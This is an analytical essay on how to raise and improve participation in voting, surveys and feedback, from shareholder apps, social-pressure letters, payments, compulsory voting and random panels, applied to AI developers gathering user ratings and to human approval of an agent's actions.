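Letting shareholders vote through an app they already use should make voting easier. In August 2021 Robinhood, a trading app popular with young and inexperienced investors, bought Say Technologies, whose system let users vote by clicking a link connected to their accounts. In *From Trading to Voting*, Wang compared companies with many Robinhood shareholders to companies with few, over the year before the purchase and the year after. The proportion of all shares voted rose by 0.6 percentage points more at the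 companies with many Robinhood shareholders.

That effect is small for such a large gain in convenience, and the estimate may still be too high. Wang cites one estimate that Robinhood users own about 0.15% of the US stock market and another of 2% to 5%. If the lower estimate is right, they must have owned an unusually large part of these companies for their votes alone to explain the rise. Wang also cites a survey in which 75% of investors had said they would be more likely to vote if they could do it in a mobile app.

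The extra votes seem to have been less careful. Investors at the companies with many Robinhood users became more likely to support management, and there was no sign that they punished companies whose shares had done badly. These companies' shares also did about 2.4% worse than the others' in the month or so after a meeting, which Wang takes as evidence of less informed voting. Share prices are a poor test of that, because the shares that small investors liked in 2021 could have done worse for many other reasons. Even so, a design that removes the effort of voting without reducing the reading needed to vote well should attract people who haven't done that reading.

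Organisers can also choose to make answering easier only when they expect to like the answers. *Managerial Reliance on the Retail Shareholder Vote* found that managers were more likely to mail the full package, which raises retail turnout, when the ballot included contentious items on which they needed support. The extra votes made management more likely to get its way. Brav and colleagues estimate that 161 proposals, not counting director elections and routine items, would have had a different result if no retail shareholder had voted. An AI developer could do much the same as these managers by showing its rating buttons mainly after tasks that went well.

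A fairer approach is to attach the request to something people are already doing, regardless of how they are likely to answer. In March 2026, Broadridge began offering eligible fund investors a choice of voting policy immediately after they finish voting shares they own directly (Broadridge 2026). These investors already vote, so the method should get a good response from them, but it won't reach the owners of roughly nine in ten retail accounts, who ignore their ballots.

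### Reminders and social pressure

A reminder helps people who meant to answer and forgot. It can also make them feel that someone is watching, which turns out to matter more. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested both effects on 180,002 households in Michigan before a primary election in August 2006. They posted one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households, chosen at random, and sent nothing to the rest. Public records then showed who had voted:

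| Letter | Turnout | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – |
| "Do your civic duty" | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| The same, and researchers will check whether you vote | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| The same appeal, with the household's own voting record | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| The same appeal, with the household's and neighbours' records | 37.8% | 8.1 |

The last two letters promised an updated chart after the election, so recipients knew that their family or neighbours would find out whether they had voted.

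The results help to explain *D*, the satisfaction of voting, in the turnout formula. Gerber and colleagues split it in two. In a simplified form of their model, a person votes if

*pB* + *I* + *qS* > *C*

Here *I* is her private satisfaction from doing her duty, *q* is the chance that other people learn whether she voted, and *S* is how much she cares what they think. The first letter appeals to *I*, and the letters with voting records raise *q*. Social pressure had about the same effect on frequent and infrequent voters, so it did not seem to destroy their sense of duty.

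The letter that listed neighbours' voting records cost 30 cents a copy to print and send, or $1.93 for every extra vote, compared with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing and $35 or more for phone calls. But many recipients rang the number on the letter and demanded to be taken off the mailing list. The effect on turnout also faded over time, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field experiments. Gerber and colleagues left out everyone who did not vote in the 2004 presidential election, so the results don't show whether the letters would persuade people who never vote to start.

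These letters were possible because US states publish who voted in political elections. Companies don't publish which small shareholders voted, and a developer that told a user's colleagues how rarely she rates answers would be invading her privacy just to get more ratings. Sharing such records is easier to defend within an organisation. A hospital could show its doctors how often each of them caught planted errors in an AI system's reports. If it showed only how many reports each had signed off, doctors would probably sign them faster.

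Milder reminders can still produce many votes if they reach enough people. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) reports that Facebook ran an experiment on its adult American users on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, encouraging them to vote, which led to about 340,000 extra votes. It also argues, speculatively, that this may have changed some close results, for example in Vermont, where Facebook's users probably favoured the Democrats. But a company could tilt a vote by sending reminders only to users likely to agree with it.

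Companies already spend heavily on getting shareholders to vote when the board might lose. Wang reports that Disney spent up to $40 million on digital outreach during a 2024 fight over board seats and won roughly 75% of the retail vote. Tesla also campaigned heavily that year, and shareholders voted about 70% of its shares, up from a previous high of 63%, according to Electrek. Neither company had a comparison group, and both votes were important enough to attract attention anyway, so it is unclear how much the campaigns raised turnout.

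### Paying people

Payment offsets the effort of answering, even when the answer is unlikely to matter. In 2011 a researcher offered a random half of 349 San Francisco residents a $25 card that would work only if they voted in the city's election. *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information* (2012), an article about the experiment on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, concludes that such payments raise political knowledge as well as turnout. People who know they will vote apparently have more reason to learn about the candidates. The article also quotes California's chief elections officer, who thought that rewards for voting appeared to be legal in the state but probably shouldn't be.

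Shineman (2013) checked the same people's records for the 2012 general election and found that those who had voted in 2011 because of the payment were generally no more likely to vote. Turnout was higher only among people whose earlier experience had also made it easier to vote and find information in future. An organiser that relies on money alone should therefore expect to keep paying.

The chance of a prize can also raise participation. La Raja and Schaffner found in *A cash lottery increases voter turnout* (2022) that cash prizes increased voting in a student government election, especially among students from poorer backgrounds. If better-off people are more likely to take part without payment, a prize could make participants more representative as well as more numerous.

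But in *Leaving Money on the Table*, Shurchkov (2025) found that almost 20% of survey participants refused payment when offered a guaranteed $5 gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, or nothing. More than twice as many participants chose the gamble as chose the guaranteed card. Shurchkov suspects that the trouble of claiming a small sum put people off.

The most useful experiment for AI ratings comes from Airbnb. Between 2014 and 2016, it emailed guests who had stayed in a home with no reviews and hadn't yet written one. It offered a random group a $25 coupon for a review and sent the others only a reminder. Fradkin and Holtz (2021) report in *More Reviews May Not Help* that the coupon increased the review rate by 53%, from about 24% of stays to 37%. The additional reviews were more negative on average, which suggests that unhappy guests had been more likely to stay silent without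 payment.

Airbnb's coupons produced more representative feedback, but the extra reviews had no measurable benefit. Homes in the coupon group got slightly more bookings for a while, but for fewer nights, and later guests were no happier with their stays. Most of the homes would soon have had a review anyway. Airbnb also showed a home's star rating only after it had three ratings, and rounded the average to the nearest half star, which hid much of the new information. A developer that pays for ratings from silent users could also waste its money if its training method averages out the information they add.

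Some companies pay shareholders for turning out. Iberdrola (2026), a Spanish electricity company, offered an "engagement dividend" of €0.005 a share if its annual meeting reached a quorum of 70%. It did, and Iberdrola paid. At the company's 2025 share count, this would cost about €32 million. An owner of 1,000 shares gets €5 whether or not she votes, so the scheme gives her almost no reason to vote. It may still work as a reminder, but Iberdrola's *Quorum, voting results and resolutions* reports that the 2025 quorum was already 75.55%, so the company didn't need any more votes than it got that year to meet the target.

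In Taiwan, companies give presents to individual shareholders. FTV News interviewed people queuing for soap and other household goods, including an investor with six shares in each of two companies. Such gifts attract people whose stakes are far too small to justify voting. But shareholders can collect a gift without reading the accounts, and people can click through a paid survey without reading the questions carefully. An organiser that wants attention has to pay for it specifically, for example with a bonus for catching planted errors.

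### Requiring an answer

Compulsory voting raises turnout more than any letter urging people to vote. Hoffman, Leon and Lombardi, in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, studied Austria, where states introduced and abolished the duty to vote at different times. Fines that the authorities seldom enforced raised turnout by about ten percentage points. The additional voters tended to have little interest in politics or knowledge of it, and their votes made no detectable difference to election results or public spending.

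The size of the fine seems to affect turnout much less than the duty to vote does. Peru cut its fine for not voting in 2006, by different amounts in different districts. León Ciliotta, Martinez and Gonzales (2019), in *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?*, found that a fine about $3 higher raised turnout by only half a percentage point. When Peruvians reach 70 and no longer have to vote, turnout falls by almost ten points, and by age 75 it has fallen by 40. Old age explains some of that decline, but in Chile, where voting was voluntary, turnout fell by only five points between the ages of 69 and 75. The researchers calculate that abolishing the fine would reduce turnout by less than a fifth as much as abolishing the duty. A duty also carries other sanctions, such as restricted access to public services, and people learn from it what others expect of them.

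In the first round of Peru's presidential elections, blank and invalid ballots made up 86% of the extra votes that the higher fine produced. The proportion was much lower in Austria, where between 15% and 30% of the people whom the law brought to the polls cast an invalid ballot, according to Eurasia Review's *Compulsory Voting, Turnout And Government Spending*. The Peruvian figure covers people who voted to avoid a few dollars in fines, and they may have cared least about the election.

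Voting is an established duty in Australia. Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election* reports turnout of 90.7% and an invalid vote rate of 5.6% for the lower house, so about 86% of enrolled voters cast a valid vote. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Informal Ballot Paper Review* (2026) examined about 250,000 invalid ballots, mostly from districts with many of them. A quarter were blank, and two-thirds contained mistakes, such as a gap in the numbering, that suggest the voter was trying to cast a valid vote.

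Careless votes that look valid are more of a problem, because nobody can remove them from the count. In a survey by Freire (2020), many Brazilians admitted to voting at random just to obey the law, and they did it more often in elections that attract less attention. If 60 people answer a yes-or-no question sincerely and 70% of them say yes, while 40 others choose at random, the organiser sees about 62% support. With enough random answers, any clear preference looks like an even split.

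Making participation a duty can also widen the gap between groups. *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality* (Cepaluni and Hidalgo, 2015) found that compulsory voting in Brazil raised turnout at least twice as much among more educated people as among less educated people. Compulsory voting also doesn't seem to increase political knowledge, even when it raises turnout, according to research summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

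Permission prompts and mandated reviews already require an answer, so these findings apply to them directly. An organiser can at least offer the equivalent of a blank ballot, an "I can't judge this" button that sends the case to someone else. Without it, a reviewer who doesn't understand a case has to guess, and her guess goes on record as a judgement.

### Fewer requests, at better moments

Asking less often should leave people more time for each request, but the evidence for this is less direct than for letters or payments. Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands late in a session, though fatigue may not be the only reason. Australian districts with more candidates, where voters have to number more boxes, had more invalid ballots.

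An organiser who wants to ask less often needs some way of choosing what to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and a user who must approve each one catches 14% of the dangerous actions, or about three. If a filter instead selects 100 actions for her, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and the extra time for each lets her catch half of those, she stops eight. But she never sees the other four, and if the filter consistently misses one kind of dangerous action, such as commands that look routine, she can't discover it. The organiser can reduce this risk by adding a few randomly chosen actions that the filter didn't select, and improving the filter if people find dangerous ones among them.

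Participation also depends on when people are asked. A request in the middle of a task competes with the task for attention, which may be why Google's developers rarely rated their assistant. Asking at the end avoids the interruption, but by then the agent may have deleted files. The organiser can therefore collect ratings after the task but has to ask about irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

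### Showing people what their answers changed

Many organisers promise to tell participants what became of their input, reasoning that people who can see their influence will answer again. The closest field experiment is a 1999 study of recycling by Schultz, which Gerber and colleagues describe. Schultz gave households weekly reports as part of the 17-week experiment. Families recycled more when they learned how much they or their neighbourhood had recycled, but not when they only read about the benefits to the environment.

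Those reports told people what they had done but not what it had achieved, so the experiment supports giving participants feedback in general more than it supports showing them their influence. Showing influence is also awkward, because an honest developer would have to tell most people who rate a chatbot that their rating made no detectable difference. The developer might be tempted to exaggerate, or to publicise only the few suggestions it adopted. It can avoid this by reporting on the group, for example that 600 people answered, 62% wanted shorter replies, and the next version's replies are shorter. Such a report is more convincing when the group is small enough for each person to have mattered.

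### Drawing people by lot

The designs described so far all try to get more people to answer. A civic lottery asks far fewer people and tries much harder to get each of them to take part. The organiser invites people chosen at random from a list of everyone affected, and usually pays them, explains the question and gives them time to consider it.

This gives the person who receives the invitation more reason to respond. One answer among 600 has 50 times the weight of one among 30,000, and she can be paid for her time. If she ignores the invitation, the organiser knows and can ask again.

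Many people still decline to take part. In 2020, committees of the British Parliament held a citizens' assembly on climate change. The organisers first posted invitations to 30,000 households. About 6% of the invitations led to a volunteer, and the organisers chose some 110 members from these volunteers. Acceptance rates below 10% are normal for assemblies that take up several weekends. A paid online task of an hour requires much less of people, so an organiser can hope for a higher rate.

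Some groups accept invitations more often than others, so organisers stratify the panel to give each age group or region, for example, its proper share. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are heavy users. The developer invites 200 heavy and 800 light users, and 180 heavy and 420 light users accept. If 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users support a feature, true support is 46%, but support on the panel is 49% because heavy users are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its real share of users gives 46%. This corrects only for differences that the developer has recorded.

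A small sample can serve a large population because its precision depends almost entirely on the number of answers. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of answers and *p* is the proportion who say yes. In 95 of every 100 samples, the result will fall within this margin of the true figure. With 600 answers and *p* at one half, the margin is four percentage points. It is four points for a million users and also for 100 million. The size of the population makes a noticeable difference only when the sample covers a large part of it.

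### An open call and a random panel compared

Suppose a developer with 1,000,000 users wants to know whether they support a new feature. It can invite everyone to answer, and 3% do. Or it can draw 1,000 users at random and pay them, and 60% answer. In both cases, assume that support is 20 points higher among people who answer than among those who don't:

| | Open call | Random panel |
|---|---|---|
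| People asked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| People who answer | 30,000 | 600 |
| Margin of sampling error | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| Bias from those who don't answer | 19.4 points | 8 points |
| Expected result if true support is 50% | 69.4% | 58% |

The open call gives a precise estimate of support, but it is too high. The panel will usually show between 54% and 62% support, which is still too high but much closer to the true figure. At these response rates, the open call is more accurate only if support differs by less than about two percentage points between people who answer and people who don't.

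The panel's advantage comes mainly from its assumed 60% response rate, which is ambitious. If only 6% accepted, as in the British assembly, the bias would be 18.8 points, almost as large as in the open call. Drawing names at random does not prevent nonresponse bias if nearly everyone drawn says no. Stratifying would remove part of this bias, but organisers should spend most of their money on getting the people they drew to respond.

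The developer could do this in two rounds. After 600 people have answered, it picks 100 of the remaining 400 at random and offers them several times as much. If 80 accept, it counts them as representing all 400. Only the equivalent of 8% of the original sample is then missing, so the same 20-point gap would produce a bias of 1.6 points. The margin of error rises to about five points because these 80 answers are weighted so heavily. People who refuse the higher offer may be more unusual than the rest, so the remaining bias could be larger than 1.6 points, but the developer would still have a far better idea of what the users who did not respond at first think.

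The panel is also affordable. At $30 each, the first 600 people cost $18,000, a small expense for a company with a million paying customers. If each of those customers instead spent five minutes on the question, it would take more than 80,000 hours in total.

### People who are not drawn

A random panel leaves most people without a say. In the example, 999,000 users never receive the question. If the developer held a new draw every month, it would reach at most 1.2% of its users a year, and the average user would wait more than 80 years for a turn.

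Supporters of civic lotteries reply that everyone has the same chance of selection. An open call offers everyone a say, but 97% of users in the example don't respond, and those who do aren't representative. A silent user's views are more likely to affect the result when 600 people, many of them like her, answer on behalf of everyone.

A panel works well for someone who wants the result to reflect what users think. It works less well for someone who wants to speak for herself, and it misses problems that nobody on the panel has noticed. A group that makes up 1% of users would have about six members among 600 respondents, too few to measure its views. The organiser can draw extra people from such groups and give each of their answers less weight in the total. The organiser can also keep an open comment page, so that anyone can raise a problem and the panel can judge how much it matters.

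Some decisions don't suit a panel. A panel of six hundred strangers can advise on which actions an agent should ask about by default, but it can't decide whether the agent should send a particular user's email.

### Whether more participation means worse answers

Another objection is that people stay silent because they have nothing useful to contribute. The blank ballots in Peru, the uninterested voters in Austria and the Robinhood investors who backed management regardless of performance are all evidence for this. Fulay and colleagues say that most retail investors lack the time, resources and expertise to study each policy, even if they had better policies to choose from. On this view, raising turnout adds noise and may drown out informed people.

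How serious this is depends on the question. A guess about a matter of fact, such as whether a merger is priced fairly, makes the vote less accurate. But whether a chatbot should mention a user's health problems without being asked depends partly on what users want, and excluding uninformed people also excludes their preferences. Many decisions about AI involve both kinds of question, and organisers can separate them by asking experts how often a rule would cause harm and asking the public how much harm is acceptable.

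Participation and knowledge can also rise together. The San Francisco payment gave people a reason to learn, while Peru's fine mostly produced blank ballots. The two experiments vary in too many ways to show why the results were different, but a panel can do more than either by paying people for the time they spend studying. Six hundred people with an hour each have time to read the arguments on a question, but 30,000 people with two minutes each do not, even though they spend more time in total.

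After studying the question, panel members know more than the users they represent and may no longer agree with them. Whoever writes the briefing can also steer the result. A developer should therefore let its critics write part of the briefing and record the panel's answers before and after reading it. If support for a feature falls from 58% to 35%, the developer learns that users like the idea at first but that many would probably change their minds if they knew more.
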